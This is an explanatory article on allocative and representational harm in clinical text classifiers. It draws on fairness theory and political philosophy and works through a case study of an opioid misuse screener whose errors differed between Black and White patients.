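# Allocative and representational harm from group disparities in clinical text classifiers

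## The two harms and how a classifier's errors are counted

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) is the computer analysis of medical notes and other health-related writing. Much of the information a hospital holds about its patients is free text, such as the history a nurse takes on admission, a social worker's account of a conversation, or the summary a doctor dictates at discharge. Many clinical NLP programs are classifiers, which assign each case to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. If a patient's notes score above the threshold, the program flags the chart with a label such as "possible opioid misuse".

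That flag can prompt an addiction specialist to offer treatment the patient would not otherwise have had. It can also stay in the record, where the next doctor reads it before meeting the patient and takes a complaint of pain less seriously. Such programs make mistakes, which may affect one group of patients more than another. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning (the building of programs that learn their rules from data) divide the resulting harm into two kinds. Allocative harm (sometimes "allocational") is the unfair denial to a group of a resource, service or opportunity, such as a referral or a treatment. Representational harm arises when a system stereotypes, demeans or fails to recognise a group, and so helps to keep it in a lower social standing.

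### Where the distinction comes from

Both terms date from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach set them out in a joint paper. Crawford also presented them to a much larger audience that year in "The Trouble with Bias", her keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* put the attendance at nearly 8,000. Gizmodo (2017) quoted her definitions. An allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Representational harms occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", and Crawford added that this can happen whether or not anyone loses a resource. Subordination here means that one group has lower standing than others in respect, credibility or power.

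According to the technology publisher Packt Hub's notes on the talk, allocation happens at a particular moment, in a discrete transaction that anyone with the data can count, whereas representation affects attitudes and beliefs slowly and is much harder to formalise or track. Most of the technical literature at the time used "bias" to mean allocative harm.

To show how the two harms connect, Crawford used a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for a name common among Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may turn the applicant down. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, apply the example to lending. Discrimination against loan applicants because of the advertisements would be an allocative harm,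 but the repeated link between Black names and crime is a representational harm even if no such discrimination follows. *Fairness in representation* (2019) defined two notions of stereotyping mathematically, traced how they lead to allocative harms later in a machine-learning pipeline, and tested remedies on synthetic data.

The usual definitions in NLP come from *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 survey of 146 papers on bias by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues. Allocational harms arise when an automated system distributes resources, such as credit, or opportunities, such as jobs, unfairly across social groups. Representational harms arise when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Only four of the surveyed papers offered a way to measure or reduce allocational harm.

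This definition differs slightly but importantly from Crawford's. She defined representational harm by an effect, the reinforcement of subordination, while the survey defines it by what the system outputs. The two definitions will not always pick out the same cases, because an output can be unflattering without changing anyone's standing, and a neutral-looking output can lower a group's standing over time.

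A program that reads clinical notes to decide who gets a specialist's visit is a language system whose whole purpose is allocation, and its output also describes a person. It doesn't fit well with an assumption common in this literature. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) says that language and image systems rarely allocate opportunities or resources, and are therefore less prone to allocational harm than systems in employment, finance or housing. That is fair for a photo tagger.

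### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

Crawford divided representational harm into five types: stereotyping, recognition, denigration, under-representation and ex-nomination (leaving the dominant group unnamed, as though it were the norm). Later authors have mostly used three types: stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Katzman and colleagues add reification, which means treating a social group as natural and fixed when its boundaries are conventional and disputed. Their example is software that sorts faces into two genders by appearance.

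*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) applies these categories to ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes. The audit places a word *w* and a patient description *D*, such as "Black female", in a template sentence from clinical writing and measures P(*w* | *D*), the probability the model gives to the word given that description. White male patients are the reference group. The audit defines stereotyping as a P(*w* | *D*) that reflects group associations at odds with clinical evidence. Erasure means that the probabilities systematically under-represent certain attributes for a group, and demeaning means that they carry negative evaluative characterisations of the group.

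The phrase "at odds with clinical evidence" limits the audit's definition of stereotyping to false generalisations, but philosophers have not settled whether a stereotype must be false. Some diseases really are more common in some groups, and a model that had learned such a difference correctly would not be stereotyping under this definition. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, follows the philosopher Erin Beeghly in holding that stereotypes maintain social hierarchies by shaping what people expect of one another, and argues that accurate generalisations can do this too. Most chief executives are men, for example, but software that always draws them as men still reinforces the expectation that they should be. Neither position is adequate on its own in medicine, because doctors need to know about true differences in risk, but a true difference in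 the rate of opioid misuse, if there were one, could still lead staff to doubt every member of the group with the higher rate.

A more basic difficulty is that "harm" sometimes means what a system does and sometimes what happens to people as a result. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which distinguishes three aspects of an utterance. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words in their order. The illocution is the purpose they serve, here a request. The perlocution is whatever happens as a result, which may be that someone passes the salt, or passes the pepper instead.

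Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutionary acts, in other words as system behaviours. The representational harm is the perlocutionary effect, and the effect that counts is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, an ordering of groups that gives some of them more power, status or opportunity than others. Their definitions of the three behaviours run as follows:

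- A stereotyping act presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats some trait as a mark of genuine membership. The tone may be hostile, neutral or admiring.
- A demeaning act also sets a group apart and takes power from it, without treating any trait as the mark of a true member.
- An erasing act makes a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, for example by denying that a group exists or by playing down what its members suffer.

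A sentence reporting that gay people may face discrimination at work brings a hierarchy to mind, which Corvi and colleagues call activating it. To entrench the hierarchy, the sentence must also assert that it is right, or justify, enforce or redraw it. By the same reasoning, recording a patient's ethnicity in a note is not a harm, but giving it as a reason to distrust the patient would be.

Under this framework, the opioid flag's words are "possible opioid misuse", the act is describing one patient as a likely misuser, and the effects can include a referral, a refused prescription, or a doctor's colder manner. Corvi and colleagues built the framework for systems that generate language and expect it to need some adaptation elsewhere; a classifier's label is closer to a bare proposition than to a sentence someone has composed.

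They argue that "Women are terrible at math" stereotypes a group but "Sally is terrible at math" does not, even if Sally is a woman, because the sentence does not connect her ability to her sex. They call the second a harm of individual characterisation. An opioid flag resembles the sentence about Sally, since it describes one person and mentions no group. Katzman and colleagues likewise reserve representational harm for harm to a group's standing, which affects every member. A further problem, then, is to explain how a flag can be a representational harm at all.

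*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) distinguishes instance harms, which a single output causes, from distributional harms, which appear only across many outputs. For example, the sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man causes a distributional harm. If a classifier wrongly flags one group's patients far more often than another's, each wrong flag is a mistake about one patient, but together they give hospital staff a false impression of the group.

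### Fair shares and equal standing

Political philosophers were debating a similar pair of ideas two decades before Crawford's talk. In *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, Fraser (1996) described two kinds of claims of justice. Claims for redistribution seek to restructure the economy to remedy economic wrongs such as exploitation, exclusion from decent work and material deprivation. Claims for recognition seek to change how people see and value one another to remedy cultural wrongs. These wrongs include nonrecognition, in which a culture's authoritative ways of speaking and interpreting make a group invisible, and disrespect, the routine disparagement of a group in public stereotypes or everyday dealings. Erasure closely resembles nonrecognition, and demeaning closely resembles disrespect.

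Fraser placed social groups along a spectrum. At one end is the working class as orthodox Marxists understand it. Its disadvantages all stem from the economy, and it does not need its distinctness recognized because it aims to stop being a class. At the other end are groups whose low position comes from the status order, in which others deny them esteem and prestige. Groups between the two ends suffer both kinds of disadvantage, and Kong, drawing on Fraser's later work, gives race and gender as examples. Racial injustice includes unemployment and low pay as well as values that treat whiteness as the standard. Fraser concluded that justice requires both redistribution and recognition.

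Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, criticized a view she named luck egalitarianism. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), a reply to her, restates that view as the aim of removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did nothing to bring on themselves. Anderson objected that the view reduced equality to a question of who holds how much of certain divisible goods, when actual movements for equality had wanted more. Disabled people, for instance, had campaigned against stereotypes that cast them as "stupid, incompetent, and pathetic", a complaint that money could not resolve. She proposed that the aim of equality is to end oppression and to create a community whose members relate to one another as equals.

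Kong applies these arguments to the two harms. Distributive equality, the fair division of goods and opportunities, explains what is wrong with allocative harm but not what is wrong with representational harm. To explain the second, Kong uses relational equality, the ideal that people should deal with one another as equals. Anderson's later work describes three kinds of hierarchy that violate this ideal. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes portray some groups as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give less weight to some groups' interests. In a hierarchy of domination, some people hold unaccountable authority over others. Kong assigns stereotyping and demeaning to the hierarchy of esteem, and erasure and reification to the hierarchy of standing.

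On the relational view, subordination is a wrong in itself, even when everyone receives an equal share. A hospital might give every patient the right treatment on time while its software describes patients from one group as unreliable and staff speak to them accordingly. An auditor who looked only at treatments would find no problem, but those patients would still have a complaint, because the hospital treats their word as counting for less. *Equality, Identity and Social Justice* describes stigma as depriving people of standing as full partners in social interaction. That standing matters a good deal in a medical consultation, where much of the evidence is the patient's own account.

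Kong considers a serious objection, that respect may be just one more good, which a theory of fair distribution could cover by requiring equal shares. Negative stereotypes would then be burdens, and a fair system would spread them evenly. Kong gives three replies. First, esteem and standing are relations between people, so nobody can distribute them to individuals separately. Second, as Iris Marion Young argued, respect is a matter of what people can do in relation to one another and of the rules that govern them, rather than something they have. Third, the reason for distributing respect equally must be that people are moral equals, which is already the relational principle.

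The first two replies are weaker than the third. Young said that opportunities, like respect, are a matter of doing rather than having, yet Kong accepts distributive equality as a way to address lost opportunities. If opportunities can be distributed in some useful sense, it is not obvious why respect cannot. The third reply does not depend on the distinction between doing and having. Spreading insults evenly across all patients would satisfy a rule of equal shares, but hardly anyone would call the result respectful, so the rule must be a proxy for some other concern.

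Someone may accept that people should relate as equals and still doubt that a particular program output affects how they do. Blodgett and colleagues criticised papers that justified their interest in stereotypes by pointing to later losses, such as in hiring, that the papers never measured. They urged researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Corvi and colleagues go further and count entrenchment as an effect that occurs at the moment of output. This makes it true by definition that the output had an effect, but leaves open how large the effect was. If a model produces an ugly association on a research server and no one reads it, it is hard to believe the claim that some group now has lower standing. Where doctors do read the output, the claim is reasonable and testable. A test would have to look for effects on belief and feeling, which Corvi and colleagues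 treat separately.

Not everyone accepts that the economic and the cultural can be separated so neatly. Young, in *Unruly Categories*, accused Fraser of retreating from the insight that the material effects of an economy are bound up with culture. But Fraser's position was less stark than that. Fraser, in *Rethinking Recognition*, described culture as a site of injustice in its own right and also as deeply entangled with economic inequality. They disagreed mostly about whether it helps to analyze the two separately when they occur together in life. It does help for a flag on a chart, because finding an allocative harm requires following the treatment, while finding a representational harm requires learning what readers of the chart came to believe.

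### Where unequal accuracy belongs

A classifier may work less well for some patients than for others. For example, it may detect depression in one group's notes but often miss it in another's. Researchers disagree about whether this is an allocative harm, a representational harm, or neither.

Blodgett and colleagues classified differences in system performance as representational harm, partly for convenience. They sorted the papers in their survey mainly by whether these dealt with stereotyping, and grouped the remaining representational concerns together because most were too vague to divide further. There is also a conceptual argument for the choice. Crawford's list included "recognition", which *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) defines as an algorithm's inaccuracy in recognition tasks. In the narrow sense, this is a technical fault, such as a camera wrongly reporting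 that an Asian person has blinked. In the broad sense, according to Packt Hub's notes, the harm concerns dignity, and the test is whether the system works for you. Kong similarly treats the poor performance of face recognition on Black women as erasure, because selling a product despite its failure on one group shows whose interests its makers had in mind.

Rauh and colleagues preferred a separate category, capability fairness, which they define as performance that is equal across groups or differs only with good justification. Their reason was practical. Tests of language models rarely measure who benefits or is harmed when the text is used, but anyone can compare scores on a task, and a gap in scores gives some reason to expect a gap in benefits later. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the fairness-testing package Fairlearn, likewise lists "quality of service" as a harm beside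 allocation, and says the package suits these two best because they are the easiest to measure.

Corvi and colleagues keep quality of service as a separate harm but move it closer to allocation. In their scheme, representational harm entrenches a hierarchy, while allocation and quality-of-service harms enact one by distributing power, resources or opportunities along its lines. Wallach co-wrote the original 2017 paper, the 2020 survey that classed unequal performance as a representational harm, and this scheme, so even the people who framed the question have hardly settled it.

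The harm that a hospital classifier's errors can cause depends on which decisions rely on its output. *From model failure to system harm* describes five stages. A weakness in the data or design leads to a fault in the program's behaviour, such as a missed case. Staff then accept, question, ignore or check the output. Their response changes a test, a treatment, a referral or an entry in the record. Harm may follow unless someone catches the error first. If patients can see a specialist only when the classifier flags them, a higher miss rate for one group is clearly an allocative harm, because more patients in that group miss a visit they need. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes the general pattern, in which models trained on unrepresentative data can concentrate clinical benefits among patients who are already well represented.

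If a nurse asks every patient the same questions regardless of the flag, the same miss rate may harm nobody. Unequal accuracy is then better described as a warning of allocative harm than as an instance of it. A separate category is useful when someone has measured a gap in performance but nobody has yet traced its consequences. The gap can still be read as representational harm, because a program that cannot recognise illness in the way one group describes it has in some sense failed to recognise the group, whatever happens to the referrals.

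### Counting the errors

All these arguments rest on error counts, and errors can be counted in several ways. In the invented example below, a classifier screens the notes of 200 patients for a condition. The patients are in two groups of 100, and 20 patients in each group have the condition.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Ill, not flagged | 4 | 8 |
| Well, flagged | 8 | 12 |
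| Well, not flagged | 72 | 68 |

The false negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier misses. It is 20% in Group A (4 of 20) and 40% in Group B (8 of 20). Recall, which doctors usually call sensitivity, is one minus the false negative rate, so it is 80% in Group A and 60% in Group B. The recall gap is the difference between the two groups' recall, which is 20 percentage points.

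The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the classifier flags. It is 8 out of 80 (10%) in Group A and 12 out of 80 (15%) in Group B. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It is 16 out of 24 (about 67%) in Group A and 12 out of 24 (50%) in Group B.

Demographic parity means that a classifier flags every group at the same rate, regardless of each group's rate of illness. The classifier here meets it, with 24 flags per 100 patients in each group. Someone who checked only demographic parity would pass this classifier, even though it misses twice as many ill patients in Group B and puts 50% more mistaken flags on that group's charts.

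Calibration concerns the risk score behind the flag. A classifier is well calibrated in each group if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients in that group who are given a 20% risk have the condition. Suppose that every flagged patient in the table had a score of 67%. The score would be right for Group A but much too high for Group B, where only half of the flagged patients are ill, so a doctor who saw the same score on two charts could be looking at patients with different risks.

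A risk score is a model's estimate, based on what happened to other people who share certain chosen characteristics with the patient. Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal* that nobody can measure an individual's risk directly, as one measures blood pressure, and that choosing different characteristics changes the estimate, often by a lot. They note an uncomfortable overlap with prejudice, which also judges a person by the record of a group.

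One might hope to equalise all of these measures at once. When the condition is more common in one group than in the other, that is impossible for any classifier that makes mistakes. Write *p* for the share of a group that has the condition, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If *r* and *f* are the same for two groups and *p* is not, precision has to differ. Paulus and Kent give the example of a test with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups, one with 20 ill patients in every 100 and the other with 30. Among flagged patients, 50% are ill in the first group and about 63% in the second. Among patients without a flag, about 6% and 10% are ill. For a result to imply the same chance of illness in both groups, the test would need a higher recall in the second group and a false positive rate of about 39%,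 nearly double the first group's. When *p* differs, only a perfect test can have the same recall, the same false positive rate and the same chance of illness for each result in both groups.

This arithmetic was behind a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, in which each side used a recognised measure of fairness. Journalists at ProPublica found that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

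Since the measures conflict, choosing one means taking a view about what fairness requires. Kong reports that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), link the measures to different views of equal opportunity. Calibration fits a narrow view, that people with similar qualifications should have similar chances. Equal error rates fit a middle view, which treats mistakes as a burden that should not fall mainly on groups already at a disadvantage. Demographic parity fits a broad view about how a whole society distributes opportunity, which Barocas et al. think has more to do with institutions such as schools than with the design of a model. Suresh and Guttag doubt that predictions independent of group membership suit medicine, because sex and race can be important for understanding a patient's symptoms.

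Kong objects to the whole list because every item on it concerns distribution. Suresh and Guttag had similarly observed in 2019 that formal fairness criteria usually deal with classification and decisions, and so with allocative harm. The table above can show that Group B receives more mistaken flags, but it doesn't record what a mistaken flag leads people to think.

### Decisions in which patients want a particular answer

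Whether a missed case or a mistaken flag is the worse error depends on what the output is used for. Paulus and Kent divide decisions that rest on predictions into polar and non-polar ones. In a non-polar decision, the patient wants an accurate prediction. For example, someone deciding with a doctor whether to take a drug with serious side effects wants a risk score that is neither too high nor too low. In a polar decision, the patient wants a particular result. Paulus and Kent call a prediction positively polar when patients want to rank high because it is used to ration something desirable, such as a donor organ, an intensive care bed or a place on a disease management programme. A prediction is negatively polar when they want to rank low because it is used to trigger something that people experience as punishment or coercion, such as a child abuse investigation or an involuntary commitment.

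Paulus and Kent argue that questions of fairness belong to polar decisions, because people's interests compete only in those decisions. In non-polar decisions, they worry instead about what they call algorithmic bias, meaning faults in the data or the model that make predictions worse for some groups. In their cancer screening example, affluent people get more tests and therefore more diagnoses of certain cancers, so a model trained on diagnoses may direct still more screening to them.

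In a positively polar decision, false negatives cause most of the allocative harm, because the patients the classifier misses go without the benefit. False positives cause most of it in a negatively polar decision. The opioid flag can be either, depending on how a hospital responds to it, even if the classifier and its error rates are the same. If the hospital offers treatment, many patients with an opioid problem have reason to want the flag. If it cuts back pain relief, almost no patient does, even when the flag is correct.

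Paulus and Kent divide decisions by the patient's interest in the outcome, which leaves out the patient's interest in how the record describes them. A risk estimate that doctor and patient both want to be accurate is non-polar by their definition, and by their account raises no question of fairness. But if the model produced the estimate partly through a contemptuous association with the patient's group, and the wording on the screen conveyed that association to the doctor, the patient could still object even after receiving the right drug.

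## An opioid misuse screener that missed more Black patients

People who misuse opioids often come to hospital for another problem, such as an infected heart valve, and leave with only that problem treated. Misuse here means taking an illicit opioid such as heroin, or taking a prescription painkiller for reasons other than the prescribed ones. Hospitals can identify these patients with questionnaires, but these take staff time. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago began asking its adult inpatients about drug use in October 2017, and by the end of 2019 its staff had completed the questions for about 68% of unplanned admissions. Researchers at Rush and at Loyola University Medical Center, in the Chicago suburbs, worked on a classifier that searches for signs of misuse in the notes staff already write.

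### From the notes to a consultation

The screener described in *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses a language-processing engine to pick out the medical terms in a patient's notes and replace each with a code from a standard vocabulary. "Heroin abuse" and "history of heroin abuse" have different codes. A convolutional neural network, a model that learns which combinations of inputs go with a given answer, then turns the codes into a score between 0 and 1. Terms such as "heroin", "opiates" and "polysubstance abuse" raised the score most.

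The flag is meant to prompt an addiction consultation. A later version of the screener went into use in 2023 at the University of Wisconsin's hospital in Madison, where staff who opened a flagged patient's chart saw an alert recommending a consultation. In *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024) write that the consultation could include an assessment and brief counselling, medication such as buprenorphine or methadone, services that make drug use less dangerous, and referral to treatment outside the hospital. Earlier studies they cite link such consultations to wider use of medication and lower mortality.

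The paper also includes an anonymised note that scored 0.68, above the threshold of 0.05. A man came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and painful urination. His medical history lists a heroin overdose between a broken finger and a knee complaint. A past overdose may be a good reason to offer help, but the note contains no sign that he was still using opioids.

### Who the classifier missed

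Thompson, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, tested the original classifier for racial differences. They used the 1,000 records from its development at Loyola and 53,974 records from its later validation at Rush. The classifier missed 32% of Black patients who misused opioids and 17% of White patients who did. Its false negative rate was therefore almost twice as high for Black patients, and its recall was 15 percentage points lower.

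The study's abstract does not link these two rates to either dataset, and opioid misuse was much more common in the Loyola cohort than at Rush. About a third of the Loyola patients misused opioids, because the researchers had deliberately included many people at high risk, compared with 1.1% of patients at Rush. The Rush validation had 336 Black and 196 White patients with opioid misuse. If the two rates held there, the classifier would have missed about 108 of the Black patients and 33 of the White patients.

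Thompson and colleagues found that the Black patients the classifier missed had higher risk scores for readmission and for death than the White patients it missed. The missed Black patients also had a higher risk of death than the Black patients it identified. A hospital relying on the classifier would therefore have missed some high-risk patients, not only mild cases.

It is less clear why the screener missed more Black patients. To see what drove the predictions, Thompson and colleagues fitted a simpler model that imitates the classifier's behaviour one patient at a time, then averaged the results within each racial group. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the top terms in every group, so the classifier did not seem to rely on different terms for different groups. The audit does not establish the cause, but staff may have recorded heroin use and other substance abuse less often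 for some Black patients. Notes on gravely ill patients may be mostly about the illness, which would also fit the finding on severity.

Thompson and colleagues also gave historical background, which HealthITAnalytics reports in *Machine Learning, Natural Language Processing Addresses Bias*. American policy had responded to opioid misuse among Black and Brown men in cities mainly with criminal penalties and demands for abstinence. The idea of misuse as a disease spread later, as misuse reached patients taking prescription painkillers. Clinical notes written during and after that shift may describe the same behaviour differently depending on the patient.

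### A separate threshold for each group

Thompson and colleagues removed the gap by recalibrating the classifier's output after training, and report that other error rates changed little. The simplest correction of this kind gives each group its own threshold. It works as follows:

1. Take patients whose true status the hospital knows, for example from a questionnaire, and separate them by race.
2. Choose the false negative rate that every group should have, say 17%.
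3. Within each group, rank the true cases by score and put the threshold at the score that 83% of them exceed.
4. Apply the thresholds to new patients and count the errors again.

In this example, the threshold stays the same for White patients and drops for Black patients. The change affects only Black patients whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. The screener now flags all of them, including those who do not misuse opioids.

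The 2021 validation at Rush gives an idea of how many patients the classifier flags by mistake. Afshar and colleagues published its recall and precision at several thresholds, for patients of all races together, and the number of mistaken flags can be calculated from those two figures.

| Threshold | Cases found, per 100 cases | Cases missed, per 100 cases | Mistaken flags, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
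| 0.60 | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| 0.55 | 64 | 36 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 78 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.40 | 83 | 17 | 37 |
| 0.35 | 86 | 14 | 42 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.40 finds 19 more patients per 100 cases and wrongly flags 18 more. This tradeoff could be better or worse for Black patients alone.

The same change raises the false positive rate only from about 0.2% to 0.4%, because nearly 99% of the Rush patients did not misuse opioids. A report that the false positive rate stayed low can therefore be accurate even when the number of people wrongly flagged almost doubles.

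Some of these flags may be correct. The classifier at Rush was checked against patients' answers to a questionnaire, and people have reasons to hide heroin use. A trained reviewer read the charts of patients on whom the questionnaire and an uncalibrated version of the classifier disagreed. In 1,081 of these cases, the classifier had flagged a patient whose questionnaire was negative. The reviewer judged about half of them to be at least probable cases of misuse. But "probable" included patients in remission and patients with a history of misuse but no current sign of it, some of whom might well consider the flag a mistake.

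A threshold is also a single number, so adjusting it can bring only one error rate in each group to a chosen level. Setting thresholds to equalise recall meets the standard called equal opportunity. Equalised odds, a stricter standard, also requires equal false positive rates, which usually takes more than moving a threshold. Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024), in *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, studied a related problem with a neural network and national survey data instead of clinical notes. According to the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, an equalised-odds method meaningfully reduced the racial disparities in their predictions.

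*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) criticises building a separate model for each racial group, and its two main objections also apply to setting separate thresholds. First, racial categories are neither clear-cut nor mutually exclusive, so a rule that assigns each patient to exactly one will misdescribe some of them. The 2022 study of the screener's next version, for example, put Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients into one "mixed" group with anyone who had declined to answer, and it is hard to say what a threshold for that group would mean. Second, separate rules may encourage the false belief that the groups differ biologically, when the difference lies in their circumstances or their care.

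Another objection to a lower threshold for Black patients is that the hospital would label them likely opioid misusers on less evidence in the notes than it requires for White patients. The best reply is that equal scores may not reflect equal evidence. If the classifier scores Black patients too low for their actual risk, a lower threshold only corrects that error. Whether the classifier does this is an empirical question, and the answer can change when the model changes.

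### Similar misses, more mistaken flags

The next model was SMART-AI, which screens for misuse of alcohol, opioids and other drugs at once, using the notes from a patient's first 24 hours in hospital. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained it on 54,915 patients at Rush and tested it on 16,917 hospital stays there in 2020 (*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*). It found 87% of opioid misuse cases, and 76% of its opioid flags were correct.

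The racial gap in missed cases had disappeared, with a false negative rate of 0.18 for Black patients and 0.19 for White patients. These rates cover misuse of any substance, so they don't directly show whether the gap for opioids closed. The training data is one plausible reason for the improvement. Chicago has long had a heroin epidemic among middle-aged Black residents, and Afshar and colleagues note that Black patients made up a larger share of the training group than they would in most health systems.

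The false discovery rate (one minus precision) is the share of flagged patients who do not have the condition. It was 0.29 for Black patients and 0.22 for White patients, with confidence intervals that just touch. The abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.03 for both groups, but the detailed results show 0.03 for Black patients and 0.01 for White patients.

The test included 6,190 stays by Black patients and 6,156 by White patients. Based on the published rates, SMART-AI wrongly flagged about 149 stays by Black patients and about 81 by White patients. Different rates of misuse do not explain this gap. Misuse was somewhat more common among the Black patients (7.2% against 5.7%), so with equal false positive rates their flags would have been more reliable than those for White patients, but they were less reliable.

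Afshar and colleagues say that the model may overestimate risk for Black patients, and suggest considering a correction before any hospital uses it. If they are right, lowering the threshold, which was the remedy for the old classifier, would worsen the new model's overestimate. Black patients may also have under-reported misuse on the questionnaire more often than White patients did, in which case some of the extra flags were correct. Only a chart review by race could distinguish these explanations.

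Such programs' errors can also differ by age. SMART-AI missed similar shares of patients under 45 and patients 45 or older, but 30% of its flags on the older group were wrong, against 19% on the younger. Large language models now do many tasks that once needed a purpose-built classifier, and their gaps can be wider. In a 2026 Australian study, one such model identified 88% of younger people who inject drugs but only 54% of older ones. This 34-point gap in recall is more than twice the one that Thompson and colleagues found between Black and White patients.

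### The Wisconsin trial

SMART-AI then went into daily use in Madison, for opioids only. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025 as *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*, and the 2024 preprint describes the design in detail. The non-randomised trial compared March to October 2023, when the alert ran on all adult wards, with the same months of 2021 and 2022, when doctors requested addiction consultations on their own judgement. It covered 51,760 hospital stays, about two-thirds of them in the earlier periods.

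The trial mainly tested whether care with the screener was at least about as good as care without it. Consultations took place in 1.35% of stays before the screener was introduced and 1.51% after, which met this test. About the same share of patients received medication for opioid use disorder, at 0.76% before and 0.71% after.

Few of the consultations came through the alert. It appeared 4,328 times during 157 hospital stays, and staff dismissed about nine in ten alerts without recording a reason. The alert led to a consultation in 34 of those stays. Doctors arranged the other 233 of the period's 267 consultations in the usual way.

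The most striking result was that the share of consultation patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 13.7% to 7.9%. A press release, UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, credits the improvement to patients whom the AI identified, but the comparison was between everyone who had a consultation in each period. The fall amounts to about 16 avoided readmissions. At the old rate, the 34 patients referred through the alert would have had about five readmissions, so even if none of them had been readmitted, that would explain less than a third of the fall. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the repeated alerts may have reminded doctors of the addiction service. But doctors may also have been referring different patients by 2023, or something else may have changed. The readmission rate among all hospital patients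 did not change.

Neither the trial's preprint nor the tables in the published supplement give the screener's error rates by race or show how many Black and White patients the alert referred. In the preprint, 53 of the 460 patients who had a consultation in the earlier periods were Black, as were 44 of the 267 in the later one, and the racial make-up of the two sets did not differ significantly. The supplement's tables include race only as a factor to adjust for. The odds of a consultation were 1.62 times as high for Black patients and 2.00 times as high for White patients as for patients of mixed, other or unknown race, but these figures combine the periods with and without the screener.

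Missed patients are particularly hard to count once a screener is in use. Rush could count them because nurses had questioned most patients anyway. The Wisconsin hospital had a formal screening process only for alcohol, so finding the patients its alert missed would have required interviewing unflagged patients or reviewing their charts. The 2026 review found that opioids were the only substance with an AI screener in actual use, and that fairness evaluations were still uncommon.

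### A referral and a label

The harm to a missed patient depends on how the hospital uses the screener. In Madison, doctors could still ask for a consultation without an alert, and usually did, so a miss meant that the doctor got no reminder. At Rush, Afshar and colleagues proposed that SMART-AI could replace the universal questionnaire and select patients for a follow-up interview. A patient the program missed would then also lose the interview, which was the most likely route to treatment. If one group's patients were missed at nearly twice the rate of another's, the allocative harm could be grave. *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) reports that overdoses killed nearly 70,000 people in the United States in the year to December 2025.

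A wrongly flagged patient has the opposite problem of being labeled by mistake. The alert in Madison described the patient as "at High Risk for Opioid Misuse". It appeared to any member of the inpatient team who opened the chart and came back until someone acted on it, a median of 10 times per stay. Only about a fifth of the flagged stays led to a consultation through the alert. Some of the other patients may have had a consultation by another route, but the rest were labeled high risk without getting the consultation that was supposed to justify the label.

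Across many patients, mistaken flags can also produce the distributional harm that Rauh and colleagues describe. In the 2020 test at Rush, 7.2% of Black patients and 5.7% of White patients had substance misuse according to the questionnaires, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. SMART-AI flagged about 8.3% and 6.0%, a difference of 2.3 points. Staff who assumed the flags were correct would have thought the racial gap was about 50% larger than the questionnaires showed.

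The original classifier may well have erred the other way. A classifier that misses more of one group's cases also puts fewer correct labels on that group, so its allocative harm can coexist with a milder representational harm. Lowering the threshold reduces the first harm but increases the second, because more Black patients are referred and more are wrongly labeled. Whether patients want the flag depends on what the hospital does with it, as with the polar decisions that Paulus and Kent describe, but the label remains visible either way.

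It is still unknown how much damage the label does. Afshar and colleagues warned in 2021 that wrongly labelling someone with opioid misuse can be highly stigmatising, and the 2022 study repeated the concern, but neither measured the effect. The Wisconsin preprint reports that all six respondents to a survey of staff who had used the alert found it helpful, but it includes no survey of patients. The label could even help some patients, since earlier research cited in the preprint found that hospital addiction services reduce stigma. Patients who saw the specialist would benefit more from this than those who had only the alert.

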